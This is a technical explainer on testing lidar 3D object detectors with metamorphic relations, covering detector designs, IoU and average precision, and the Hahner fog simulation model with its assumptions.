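# Simulated weather and sensor faults as metamorphic tests for lidar object detectors

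## Lidar, 3D object detectors and testing without labels

A lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Self-driving cars often carry one on the roof, where it spins and records the street as a cloud of 3D points. A 3D object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a point cloud and outputs a box around each car, pedestrian and cyclist.

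Developers mostly train and test detectors on scans taken on clear days with working sensors. Fog, rain, snow and hardware faults all change the point cloud, but few recordings of such conditions have the hand-drawn boxes, or labels, that testers need to check a detector's output. Testers can work without these labels by using metamorphic testing, in which they alter a clear scan as fog or a dead laser would and compare the detector's boxes before and after. The test's usefulness depends on the rule for what the detector should still find and on how closely the simulation matches real weather.

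### From a laser pulse to a point

A lidar sensor sends out a short pulse of near-infrared light and waits for the reflection. The light covers the distance twice, so if the reflection arrives after a time $t$, the range is $R = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A wall 30 m away returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds. The range and the direction of the pulse give the point's position. The sensor stores this position as three coordinates, along with a fourth number, the intensity, which measures the strength of the reflection.

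Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, treat the returning signal as a curve of received power against range. In their model a pulse lasts 20 to 40 nanoseconds, so even a flat wall produces a hump three to six metres long on that curve, and the electronics have to pick one place on it as the range (commonly the rising edge). In clear air the top of the hump has the height

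$$P_{\max} = \frac{C_A P_0 \beta_0}{R_0^2}$$

Here $P_0$ is the peak power of the outgoing pulse, $\beta_0$ is the reflectivity of the surface, $R_0$ is its range and $C_A$ is a constant of the sensor. The same surface at twice the distance therefore returns a quarter of the power. A recorded scan stores only the intensity, not the curve, so Hahner and colleagues assume that intensity is a linear function of this maximum, which lets them reconstruct the signal from a stored point.

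One pulse can also hit several objects, such as the edge of a branch and then the house behind it. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a rotating lidar used in much of this research, can report both the strongest and the last return of each pulse.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each fixed at a different angle. Each laser produces one beam, also called a channel, and the HDL-64E has 64. As the sensor turns, each beam sweeps out a ring of points, and one full turn makes one scan. Angular resolution is the angle between neighbouring measurements. Vertical resolution depends on the spacing of the beams, and horizontal resolution depends on how often the lasers fire as the sensor turns.

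These angles stay the same at every distance, so the gaps between points widen with distance. In *PointRCNN*, Shi, Wang and Li (2019) give this as the reason why distant objects receive far fewer points than near ones. For example, a sensor with 0.4° between beams and 0.2° between firings would place points about 7 cm apart vertically and 3.5 cm apart horizontally at 10 m. The rear of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high would collect roughly 1,000 points at that distance but only about 40 at 50 m, because the count falls with the square of the distance. Switching off every second beam would halve both counts. A loss that hardly matters for a car close to the sensor can therefore remove most of the information about a distant one.

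### What detectors do with the points

A point cloud is an unordered list of points, and most of the space it covers is empty, whereas a camera image has a value at every pixel. Convolution, the standard operation of image networks, slides a small learned filter over a regular grid, so it is awkward to apply to point clouds. Detector designs differ mainly in how they deal with this problem. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detectors on artificially degraded scans, sorts them into pillar, voxel, point-based and point-voxel designs.

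*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard pillar detector, which divides the ground into squares 16 cm on a side and treats everything above one square as a single column, or pillar. It describes each point by nine numbers: its position, its reflectance, its offset from the average of the points in the pillar, and its offset from the pillar's centre. A small network turns these into 64 features per point, then keeps only the largest value of each feature in the pillar, so every occupied pillar ends up with 64 numbers however many points it held. Placing these numbers back on the ground grid gives a kind of image of the street from above, which ordinary 2D convolutions can process. An HDL-64E scan fills 6,000 to 9,000 pillars, about 3% of the grid. The design is fast, at 62 scans a second in the original tests, but it has no separate cells for different heights.

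*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) keeps the height information for longer. It divides the space into voxels, 3D cells measuring 20 by 20 by 40 cm, and computes features for each occupied cell from at most 35 points when the targets are cars. A KITTI scan occupies 5,000 to 8,000 voxels, around half a percent of the total, so running a 3D filter over every voxel would waste nearly all of the computation on empty ones. SECOND instead uses sparse convolution, which skips places with no input. Successive layers compress the vertical axis until a flat map remains, from which the network predicts boxes.

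PointRCNN, the point-based example, doesn't use a grid. Its designers argue that sorting points into cells rounds off their positions and loses information. They feed the network 16,384 points from each scan, repeating some at random if the scan has fewer. The network first labels every point as foreground (part of an object) or background and predicts one box from each foreground point. A second stage takes the 100 best boxes, collects the points in and just around each one, converts them to that box's coordinates and corrects the box's position, size and heading. It drops any box that contains no points.

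The point-voxel family combines the two approaches. In *PV-RCNN* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a voxel network much like SECOND's proposes the boxes, using finer cells of 5 by 5 by 10 cm. The detector then picks 2,048 keypoints from a KITTI scan, spread as far apart as possible. For each keypoint, it combines features from the surrounding voxels at four resolutions with features from nearby raw points, which restore some of the precision lost in the voxels. Finally, it collects features from the keypoints around each of 216 grid positions inside every proposed box and uses them to refine the box.

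The input to all four designs depends on which points exist and where they lie. One stray reflection is enough to occupy a pillar or a voxel. PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN also take intensity as an input, so weather that dims the returns without deleting any still changes what these networks compute.

### Scoring a box and scoring a detector

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the volume they share by the volume they cover together. Lang and colleagues use 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 m as the typical size of a car, or 9.36 m³. If a detector outputs a box of the right size for such a car but places it half a metre too far forward, the detected and true boxes share 3.4 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 8.16 m³ and together cover 10.56 m³, so the IoU is 0.77. If the box is also 20 cm too far to one side, the IoU drops to 0.62.

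Tests on KITTI usually count a car as found only if the IoU is at least 0.7, and a pedestrian or cyclist only if it is at least 0.5. The first of those two boxes passes and the second fails, although the difference would hardly matter to a driver. For a car of this size, a sideways error of 29 cm is enough to make the box fail.

Average precision (AP) scores a detector as a whole. The detector attaches a confidence to each box, and the user sets the lowest confidence to accept. Accepting more boxes finds more cars but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a test set has four labelled cars, and the detector outputs five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

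| Boxes accepted | Correct boxes | Precision (share of boxes that are correct) | Recall (share of cars found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |

AP averages precision over all levels of recall. For each level, it uses the best precision at that recall or higher. In the example, this precision is 100% for the first half of the recall range, 75% for the next quarter and zero for the last quarter, because the detector never finds the fourth car. The AP is therefore 68.75%.

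The official KITTI server calculates AP from the precision at 40 levels of recall. Older papers used 11, which would give 68.2% here. The choice shifts real results by a similar amount. PV-RCNN scores 84.83 with 40 levels and 83.90 with 11, on the same cars in the same scans. AP figures from different papers are comparable only if the IoU threshold and the number of recall levels match.

### The clean datasets

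Three public datasets supply most of the clear scans. KITTI, from 2012, has about 15,000 scans from a 64-beam lidar, with labels only for objects also visible in the forward camera's images. nuScenes, from 2019, has about 40,000 labelled scans from a 32-beam lidar, collected over 1,000 short drives. The Waymo Open Dataset, first released in August 2019, has about 230,000 scans from a 64-beam main lidar, with labels all the way round the car. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that nuScenes also scores detections differently, matching a predicted box to a labelled one by the distance between their centres on the ground rather than by IoU.

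In the Waymo results, detection accuracy falls with distance as the points thin out. PV-RCNN's AP for vehicles is 91.92 within 30 m of the sensor, 69.21 between 30 and 50 m, and 42.17 beyond that. PointPillars falls from 81.01 in the nearest band to 27.94 in the farthest. These figures cover only vehicles with at least five points on them, so they leave out the hardest cases. Even on clean data, then, a detector at long range has little margin for losing more points to simulated fog.

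### Replacing the missing label

Computing AP requires labels, and few labelled lidar scans exist for bad weather. Collecting and labelling scans is slow and expensive in any conditions, and a team that wants bad weather must also wait for it. In 2021 Hahner and colleagues could name two lidar datasets that allowed evaluation in bad weather: the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset, which covers snowfall, and Seeing Through Fog, which covers fog, rain and snow. They found that too few foggy scans existed to train a network. More datasets have appeared since, but in 2024 Song and colleagues still called the cost of large real collections prohibitive and gave that as the reason so many researchers had turned to simulation.

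Real recordings also make it hard to isolate the effect of weather. A foggy scan and a clear scan come from different days, usually with different traffic on different streets, and any of these differences could cause a drop in AP between them. Kong and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing lidar models across datasets, where labelling rules and recording methods differ along with the sensor. Altering a copy of one scan avoids this problem because everything except the alteration stays the same.

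Metamorphic testing uses no labels. It was developed for programs whose correct output is not known in advance. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 to twelve digits, but can still check that the program gives the same answer for 1.3 and π − 1.3. If the answers differ, the program has a bug. This check uses a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. The relation replaces the usual test oracle, which is the criterion for deciding whether a test has passed.

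For a lidar detector $D$, a recorded scan $x$ and a simulated degradation $T$, the simplest relation is

$$D(T(x)) \approx D(x)$$

The recording $x$ is the source scan and the altered copy $T(x)$ is the follow-up scan. Suppose the detector finds a car 20 m ahead in a clear source scan. The tester then adds light fog, which weakens the car's returns a little and may scatter a few stray points near the sensor. The car has not moved, so the detector should still find it in nearly the same place. If the new box is 10 cm further forward, its IoU with the old one is 0.95 and the test passes. If the detector produces no box for the car, the tester has found a failure without having to label the car by hand.

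Benchmarks such as *Robo3D* rest on the same premise but keep the labels. One degradation in *Robo3D* deletes some of the points on vehicles to imitate dark paint that returns little light. Kong and colleagues leave the labelled boxes unchanged, because the vehicles would still be there. They apply eight kinds of degradation at three strengths each, which turns the 3,769 labelled validation scans of KITTI into 90,456. This approach requires labelled clear scans, whereas a metamorphic test can run on any recording, including the unlabelled ones that a test fleet collects every day.

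The drawback is that the test treats the detector's own output on the clear scan as correct. If the detector misses a car in both the clear and foggy scans, the outputs agree and the test doesn't catch the error. If it mistakes a hedge for a car in the clear scan but correctly ignores it in the fog, the test counts that as a failure. The requirement that the outputs agree also can't hold for every strength of fog. In thick enough fog, a car 60 m away returns no measurable light, so it isn't an error for the detector to stop reporting it.

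## Stating what a detector must preserve when the data worsen

To test the relation $D(T(x)) \approx D(x)$, a tester first has to define $\approx$, with one rule for when two sets of boxes agree and another for which objects the detector should still find as the weather gets worse.

### The relation in symbols

A general formula for metamorphic relations appears in *DeepRoad* (2018), a study of steering networks that work from camera images. If $p$ is a program, $f_I$ a change to its input and $f_O$ a change to its output, then for every input $x$

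$$p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x))$$

For example, if a tester rotates a lidar scan by 10°, every box should rotate by 10°. Fog and snow don't move cars, so $f_O$ leaves the boxes unchanged in weather tests.

Let $T_s$ be a transformation at severity $s$, such as light or heavy fog. The detector outputs a list of objects, each with a box $b$, a class label $l$ and a confidence $c$. A follow-up scan passes if it meets two conditions:

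- For each object $(b_i, l_i, c_i)$ in $D(x)$, there is an object $(b'_j, l'_j, c'_j)$ in $D(T_s(x))$ with $l'_j = l_i$ and $\mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b'_j) \ge \tau$.
- Every object in $D(T_s(x))$ is the match of some object in $D(x)$.

Here $\tau$ is the smallest overlap that the tester accepts. A car that disappears from the detections violates the matching condition, a false car detected in the fog violates the condition against new objects, and a box that moves too far violates both.

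Each object may have only one match, because otherwise a detector that put two overlapping boxes on one pedestrian would pass. In a dense crowd, a box may lie close enough to several others to match any of them. Hoss (2023) notes in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* that the tester then needs an optimisation algorithm to choose the pairs with the smallest total distance.

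### How much change to allow

The strictest version requires the two outputs to be identical. Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, rejected this for image detectors because boxes drift slightly from one prediction to the next. In lidar, fog changes the intensity of nearly every point, so almost every follow-up scan would also fail, even if the boxes had moved by only a millimetre.

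Allowing some drift solves this problem, but the tester then has to choose $\tau$. With a high value, the test flags harmless changes, and with a low one it misses real faults. *DeepTest* (2017), another study of steering networks, handles this trade-off by letting the steering angle vary within the network's range of error on the original images. For a lidar detector, the tester would measure how closely its boxes fit the labels on clear scans, and would not require its outputs on the clear and altered scans to agree much more closely than that.

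In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the standard without labels. They measure how often the network's prediction stays the same on the test images that the transformation changed least, then require it to stay the same at least as often across all the transformed images. A lidar tester could similarly delete 1% of the points at random and use the resulting rate of agreement as the target for light fog.

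IoU is also a poor measure for long objects. Hoss gives the example of a detector that finds only the rear end of a truck. The IoU between the detected box and the full box can fall below 0.5, so the test records both a miss and a ghost object, even though the detector has correctly placed the part that matters to a car driving behind. Lowering $\tau$ far enough to accept this box would risk matching boxes that belong to different objects.

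A tester must also decide what to do about confidence. Suppose the detector's output includes only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. A car whose confidence slips from 0.52 to 0.48 then counts as a miss, while one that drops from 0.95 to 0.55 passes. To avoid this, the tester can keep the low-confidence boxes and add a third condition:

$$c'_j \ge c_i - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, the small drop in confidence passes and the large one fails, but a large drop isn't necessarily a fault. Fog leaves the detector with less evidence, so its confidence should fall, and $\delta$ should grow with severity. *SETA* (2026), which covers systems built from several networks, treats such requirements as separate yes-or-no relations. Checking label, position and confidence separately would let the tester see which of them failed.

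Finally, the tester can combine the checks into a single score, average precision (AP). Wang uses the source detections as labels, computes AP for each follow-up image and accepts only 100%. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic light detectors, also compares outputs with AP because AP tolerates small shifts in the boxes. However, AP isn't equivalent to the two conditions above. A ghost object with a lower confidence than every correct box leaves AP at 100%, just as the last false alarm in the earlier five-box example didn't affect the score.

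A looser variant allows AP to fall by a few points over a whole dataset. This works for comparing detectors but can hide serious failures. If a detector finds 1,000 cars in the source scans and 980 of them in the follow-up scans, with no false alarms, its AP is about 98%. It would pass a test that allows a five-point fall, even if all twenty missing cars were directly ahead and within 20 m.

The number of failures can depend heavily on the criterion. In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) ran half a million tests on five lidar detectors. They counted about 48,000 failures with IoU criteria, but only 342 when they counted boxes that had shifted out of the car's own lane.

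### When a miss is unavoidable

Some metamorphic tests remove no evidence about an object. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes an experiment by Zhou and Sun, who added a few random points outside the region of interest of a self-driving system. The system then failed to detect nearby obstacles. Since points added elsewhere remove no data about an obstacle, a miss of this kind is a fault in the software.

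In the fog model that Kong and colleagues use, a point at range $R$ keeps a fraction $e^{-2\alpha R}$ of its intensity, where the attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ is the rate per metre at which the air removes light. In thick fog with a visibility of about 50 m, $\alpha$ is 0.06 per metre, so a point on a car 60 m away keeps $e^{-7.2}$, or less than a thousandth, of its intensity. If the fog returns a stronger signal than the car, the model replaces the point on the car with a point in the fog.

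At that stage, no detector can satisfy the relation, because the scan no longer contains the necessary information. Suppose a detector is correct on two clear scans, one of an empty road and one of the same road with a car 60 m ahead. If the simulated fog removes every point on the car, along with the points on the ground around and behind it, the two follow-up scans can be identical. The detector must then give the same output for both, so it either misses the car in one or reports a car that isn't there in the other.

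Whether to count such a miss depends on the purpose of the test. Hoss argues that when a pedestrian is beyond the sensor's range, recording a miss would be unfair if the test concerns only the software. If the test also covers the hardware, recording the miss is useful because it shows the limit of the sensor's range.

### Limits on what the detector must find

Some published relations set no limit on how far the data may worsen. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), a study of ChatGPT's ability to write metamorphic relations, lists one in which varying the density of a point cloud "should not fundamentally change object identification". Read literally, this requires a detector to identify a car even when no points are left on it.

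The most direct limit is a minimum number of surviving points. The tester counts the points inside each source box after the transformation and drops the object from the test if fewer than $n_{\min}$ remain. This handles each object separately, so a nearby car stays in the test in heavy fog while a distant one drops out. Choosing $n_{\min}$ is difficult because the number of points needed depends on where they fall and on the type of object. Ten points spread over the back and side of a car show its shape, but ten points on its bumper don't, and ten points describe a pedestrian much better than a truck. A high minimum also removes the objects that the weather affected most, which makes the detector look more robust than it is.

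A car might have 200 points in a clear scan, of which 180 remain in light fog and 3 in heavy fog. The detector finds the car in the clear scan but misses it in both follow-up scans.

| Follow-up scan | Points left on the car | Verdict with no minimum | Verdict with a minimum of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 180 | Failure | Failure |
| Heavy fog | 3 | Failure | Not counted |

The miss in light fog is a fault under both versions of the relation. The car has kept 90% of its points, and detectors find cars with far fewer points than that in clear weather. In heavy fog, only the version with no minimum counts the miss as a fault. The detector may be unable to meet that standard, because three points could come from a car, a bush or the fog itself. The version with a minimum avoids this problem by leaving the car out of the test, but the car is still on the road, so a tester should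 report how many objects the rule left out and how far away they were.

If the detector does find the car from its three points, the test has to ignore that box too. If the test only deleted the car from the source list, the new box would have no match, and a correct detection would be counted as a ghost object. *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a tool that inserts extra cars into recorded scenes, handles a similar case by marking any object as "DontCare" if an inserted car hides more than 90% of it.

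If a detector must still find an object only when enough of its points survive, setting a minimum share of points would give different results from setting a minimum number. A car 10 m away might drop from 1,000 points to 100. That is still plenty for a detector to work with, but under a rule that required half the original points to survive, a miss would not count as a failure.

A range limit is simpler, since the tester only has to decide how far away the detector should still find objects at each severity, for example 80 m in light fog and 30 m in heavy fog. But it treats all objects at the same distance alike, although a reflective number plate stays visible much longer than a dark coat as fog thickens. Also, the source box may lie just inside the limit and the follow-up box just outside. Hoss suggests either accepting the resulting miss or allowing matches slightly beyond the limit.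 He also warns that an excluded area can contain objects that matter, such as a pedestrian running towards the junction.

The tester can also apply the relation only up to a chosen severity, such as moderate fog. This needs no calculation for individual objects, but the test can then no longer check whether the detector still sees a car 5 m ahead in heavy fog. The test also still includes distant objects that may have lost all their points in moderate fog.

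For camera images, Hu and colleagues set the severity limit by experiment. About 2,000 people looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each image showed a car. The limit for each transformation is the amount of visual change, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which people's performance dropped significantly. For artificial frost, people's accuracy held until the visual change reached 0.84 on photographs from the ImageNet collection but only until 0.61 on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, so a tester can't reuse a limit from one kind of image on another. The ImageNet experiment alone took 80,000 answers for eight transformations. Human sight is also a poor guide to what a lidar sensor can detect. A driver may see a car's lights through fog too thick for the sensor to receive any laser light back from the car.

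### Reusing labels from clear weather

A benchmark that reuses clear-weather labels compares $D(T_s(x))$ with $y(x)$, the labelled boxes of the source scan. Like a metamorphic test, it therefore assumes that

$$y(T_s(x)) = y(x)$$

This is true of the street, but the scan may not contain enough for a detector to find every object. If heavy fog removes every point on a fifth of the labelled cars, a detector that reports only what the scan supports can find at most 80% of the labelled cars, so its AP can't exceed 80.

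The unavoidable misses also narrow the apparent gap between detectors. Kong and colleagues use the corruption error, which is a detector's error on transformed scans divided by a baseline detector's error on the same scans. Suppose the detector scores an AP of 70 and the baseline scores 60. Their errors are 30 and 40, which gives a corruption error of 75%. If no detector could have avoided 20 points of each error, the avoidable errors are 10 and 20, and their ratio is only 50%.

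### When the source detection is wrong

A metamorphic test relies on the source detections being correct, unlike a benchmark with labels. Even a broken detector that never outputs a box would pass every metamorphic weather test.

Errors in position cause subtler problems. Suppose a car is 3.9 m long and the IoU threshold is 0.7. If the detector places its box 0.8 m too far forward in both scans, each box has an IoU of only 0.66 with the true one, but the test passes because the two boxes coincide. If the source box is 0.6 m too far forward and the follow-up box 0.6 m too far back, each has an IoU of 0.73 with the true box and would count as correct, but the test reports a failure because their IoU with each other is only 0.53.

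Hu and colleagues give a small example in which the two methods disagree. An image classifier labels one of three original photographs correctly. After changes in brightness, it labels two of six altered copies correctly, so its accuracy is still one third and it meets the requirement based on labels. But it changes its answer on one of the six copies, from one wrong label to another, and on none of the three least altered copies, so it fails the requirement based on agreement.

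A tester with labelled source scans can filter out most of these cases by testing only the detections that match a label. Gao and colleagues count only errors with a confidence above 0.5. This needs no labels, but it can't catch a mistake that the detector makes confidently in both scans.

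## Simulating fog on a clear-weather scan

Fog droplets scatter light out of a laser pulse on its way to an object and back, which weakens the object's return (attenuation). Some of the scattered light goes straight back to the sensor (backscatter), and if it is strong enough, the sensor records a point in empty air. A fog simulation has to predict both effects for every point in the clear scan.

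Hahner and colleagues simulate fog using the lidar signal model from *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems* (Rasshofer, Spies and Spies, 2011). For each recorded point, they reconstruct the signal that the sensor received in clear air, calculate how fog would have changed it, and compute a new point from the result. They designed the method to produce training data, and detectors trained on that data performed modestly better in real dense fog. A tester can also use the method to make follow-up scans.

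### The lidar equation

Rasshofer and colleagues treat the received signal as the sum of echoes from every distance along the beam. The power that the sensor receives from an apparent range $R$ is

$$P_R(R) = C_A \int_0^{2R/c} H(r)\, P_T(t)\, dt$$

Here $P_T(t)$ is the power leaving the sensor at time $t$, and $C_A$ is the sensor constant introduced earlier. Light that leaves at time $t$ turns back at the distance $r = R - ct/2$, and $H(r)$ is how strongly the surroundings return light from there. The integral accounts for the length of the pulse. Light from the end of the pulse leaves later than light from the start, so the two arrive together only if the later light returned from a closer point.

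The model gives the pulse a smooth hump:

$$P_T(t) = P_0 \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2\tau_H}\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\tau_H$$

Here $\tau_H$ is how long the pulse stays above half its peak power $P_0$. Hahner and colleagues assume 20 nanoseconds for the Velodyne HDL-64E, so at any moment the sensor receives light from a stretch of air 6 m deep. Simpler versions of the lidar equation treat the pulse as instantaneous. Rasshofer and colleagues warn that this simplification doesn't work 5 to 15 m from the sensor, where scattering by fog and rain matters most.

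The response $H$ is the product of two parts, one for the air and one for whatever reflects the light. The part for the air, called the channel response, is

$$H_C(R) = \frac{\xi(R)\, e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

The $R^2$ accounts for the returning light spreading out. The exponential is the loss to fog, with a factor of two because the light crosses the fog twice. The last term, $\xi(R)$, describes the overlap between the area the laser lights up and the receiver's field of view. In many sensors the laser and receiver sit side by side, so very close to the sensor none of the lit area is in view and $\xi$ is 0. It rises to 1 once the whole lit area is in view.

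### The return from the object and the return from the fog

A car or a wall is a hard target, which returns the pulse from a single range $R_0$. Its response is $\beta_0\,\delta(R - R_0)$, where $\delta(R - R_0)$ is a spike that is zero except at $R_0$. For a surface that scatters light evenly in all directions, $\beta_0 = \Gamma/\pi$, where $\Gamma$ is the fraction of light the surface reflects.

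Because all the light from the object has crossed the same thickness of fog, the exponential comes out of the integral as a constant:

$$P_{\text{fog}}^{\text{hard}}(R) = e^{-2\alpha R_0}\, P_{\text{clear}}(R)$$

The object's echo keeps its shape and position but gets weaker. If intensity is proportional to received power, simulating attenuation takes one multiplication per point.

Fog is a soft target, which returns light from every range between the sensor and the object. Hahner and colleagues give it the constant response $\beta$ as far as $R_0$ and zero beyond, since the object blocks the beam. With $r$ defined as before, the fog's return is then

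$$P_{\text{fog}}^{\text{soft}}(R) = \beta\, C_A P_0 \int_0^{2\tau_H} \frac{\xi(r)\, e^{-2\alpha r}}{r^2}\, U(R_0 - r)\, \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2\tau_H}\right) dt$$

The function $U$ is 1 in front of the object and 0 behind it. The distance $r$ now changes within the integral, so the exponential can't be moved outside it, and the integral has no exact formula. Hahner and colleagues calculate it numerically with Simpson's rule, which fits short parabolas to the curve and adds up the areas beneath them.

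The total signal is the sum of the two returns. It usually has one hump near the sensor, from the fog, and another at the object.

### Setting the coefficients from visibility

The simulation needs values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but weather reports describe fog by its visibility. The usual measure in fog, as Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, note, is the meteorological optical range. This is the distance $V$ over which light falls to 5% of its strength:

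$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\alpha} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

A lidar pulse passes through the fog twice, so an object at distance $V$ returns only 0.25% of the light it would return in clear air.

For backscatter, Hahner and colleagues took $\beta = 0.046/V$ from Rasshofer and colleagues, who had used it with $\alpha = 3/V$ to calculate the return from fog at visibilities of about 50, 100, 150 and 200 m. Rasshofer and colleagues compared the results with signals measured out to 30 m and reported very good agreement, but warned that without calibration against real measurements, the model could be inaccurate for soft targets such as fog.

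The two formulas make $\beta$ about 1.5% of $\alpha$ in every simulated fog, so a tester has to choose only one number. At a visibility of 50 m, for example, $\beta$ is 0.00092. However, two real fogs with the same visibility can return different amounts of light to the sensor, because droplets of different sizes scatter light differently.

The alternative is to start from the droplets. Mie theory gives the exact scattering of light by a sphere, from which one can calculate $\sigma(D)$, the area of the beam that a droplet of diameter $D$ effectively blocks. If $N(D)$ describes how many droplets of each size a cubic metre contains, then

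$$\alpha = \int_0^\infty \sigma(D)\, N(D)\, dD$$

In *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) calculate $\alpha$ this way for moderate and strong advection fog, using droplet sizes from Rasshofer and colleagues. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use Mie theory and visibility to calculate both coefficients for two mathematical descriptions of droplet size. These methods need more information about the fog than a tester can get from a visibility figure alone.

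Hahner and colleagues' published code stores the integration results in tables so that it doesn't have to repeat the slow calculation for every point. The tables cover nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.2, and distances up to 200 m in steps of 0.1 m. They don't depend on $\beta$, which only multiplies the integral, so a tester can change the amount of backscatter without recalculating them.

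### The algorithm, point by point

The algorithm takes a clear scan and processes each point separately. For a point with intensity $i$, it does the following:

1. It calculates the range $R_0$ from the point's coordinates and the strength of the outgoing pulse from its intensity, as $C_A P_0 = i R_0^2/\beta_0$.
2. It weakens the original return to $i_{\text{hard}} = i\, e^{-2\alpha R_0}$.
3. It calculates the fog's return every 10 cm between the sensor and the object, and keeps the highest value, $i_{\text{soft}}$, and its range, $R_{\text{fog}}$.
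4. If $i_{\text{soft}}$ is larger than $i_{\text{hard}}$, it moves the point to the fog and gives it the intensity $i_{\text{soft}}$. Otherwise, it leaves the point in place with the intensity $i_{\text{hard}}$.

To move a point, the algorithm multiplies all three coordinates by $R_{\text{fog}}/R_0$, which brings the point closer to the sensor along the same line of sight. It also multiplies them by a random factor between ½ and 2. Without this factor, all the fog points would lie on a circle around the sensor, which doesn't happen in real scans.

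Step 1 needs a value for $\beta_0$, which a recorded scan doesn't contain. Hahner and colleagues use $10^{-6}/\pi$ for every point, chosen so that the simulated intensities resemble those in real foggy scans. A surface that reflects 20% of the light has a $\beta_0$ of $0.2/\pi$, which is 200,000 times larger, so the published value is a tuning constant rather than a real reflectivity. The published formula for the object's return also omits the factor of $2/c$ that integrating the spike $\delta$ over time should produce, and the constant has to compensate for that too.

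Suppose a car 30 m away produces a point with intensity 100. In light fog ($\alpha = 0.005$, visibility about 600 m), the point stays in place and its intensity drops to $100e^{-0.3} \approx 74$. In thick fog ($\alpha = 0.06$, visibility about 50 m), the intensity drops to $100e^{-3.6} \approx 2.7$.

Whether the fog replaces this point also depends on how close to the sensor the receiver's field of view starts to overlap the lit area. If the overlap is complete from 1 m outwards and there is none closer, the published constants give a fog return of about 0.9 in the thick fog. The car's return is still three times as strong, so the algorithm keeps the point. If the point were 50 m away with the same intensity, the car's return would fall to 0.25, while the fog's return would be about 2.6. The algorithm would then move the point to about 5 m from the sensor, before applying the random factor.

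Repeating the calculation for other fogs gives the range at which the fog's return overtakes the object's:

| $\alpha$ (per metre) | Visibility | Share of the return surviving from 30 m | Range beyond which fog replaces the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 74% | 260 m |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 55% | 150 m |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 30% | 90 m |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 17% | 60 m |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 2.7% | 36 m |
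| 0.12 | 25 m | 0.07% | 21 m |

Kilic and colleagues give the maximum range of the sensor used for KITTI as 120 m, so at the two lightest settings the simulation dims the scan without moving any points. If a detector fails at those settings, the change in intensity alone caused the failure.

### Why fog appears over open ground

Hahner and colleagues show a real scan of a foggy road with a hill on the left and open space behind a guardrail on the right. Fog is present on both sides, but the spurious points appear only on the right, where they form a half circle.

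The model explains this. The strongest light from the fog comes from the first few metres in front of the sensor, because the $1/r^2$ term makes nearby droplets much brighter than distant ones. Whether the sensor records this light as a point depends on the strength of the object's return. Suppose the hill is 15 m away and visibility is 50 m. With the same constants as before, the hill's return is about 70 times as strong as the fog's, so the sensor records the hill. If the nearest surface on the open side is 60 m away, the fog's return is about 50 times as strong as the surface's, so the sensor records a point in the fog.

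The simulation reproduces the half circle, but it can only move points that already exist. A pulse fired at the open sky leaves no point in a clear scan, so the algorithm has nothing to move, but in real fog the same pulse might return enough light to produce a point. The algorithm also never deletes a point. It keeps the stronger of the two returns even if both are far too weak for a real sensor to detect.

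### What the method assumes

**Every surface is equally reflective.** Because $\beta_0$ is the same for every point, the algorithm attributes a bright point to a strong pulse, not to a shiny surface. A stronger pulse also produces more backscatter, so the point's intensity cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{i_{\text{soft}}}{i_{\text{hard}}} = \frac{\beta}{\beta_0}\, R_0^2\, e^{2\alpha R_0}\, I_{\max}$$

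Here $I_{\max}$ is the highest value of the fog integral. The right-hand side doesn't depend on how bright the point was, so the table can give a single range for each fog. At a visibility of 50 m, a car 30 m away keeps all its points and a car 40 m away loses all of them.

In reality, the fog in front of a number plate returns no more light than the fog in front of a dark coat. Rasshofer and colleagues note that number plates, tail lights and road signs send light straight back to the sensor and can have an effective reflectivity above 10, at least fifty times that of an ordinary surface with a reflectivity of 0.2. If fog hides the ordinary surface beyond 36 m, the number plate should remain visible to about 60 m. The simulation therefore removes some of the points on a distant car that are most likely to survive real fog.

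With this simplification, the simulated fog hides objects according to distance alone. A metamorphic test can therefore require the detector to find only objects within a set range, a rule that fits these follow-up scans better than it would fit real fog.

**The model treats fog as uniform**, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ everywhere, but Rasshofer and colleagues found that droplets vary strongly across the sensor's field of view and over time, and that passing vehicles add spray near the road. The position of the fog can matter as much as its thickness. If a bank of fog with $\alpha = 0.06$ starts 20 m ahead, a pulse to a car at 30 m crosses only 10 m of it each way. The return keeps 30% of its strength, compared with 2.7% in uniform fog. The air near the sensor, where most of the backscatter would normally come from, is also clear.

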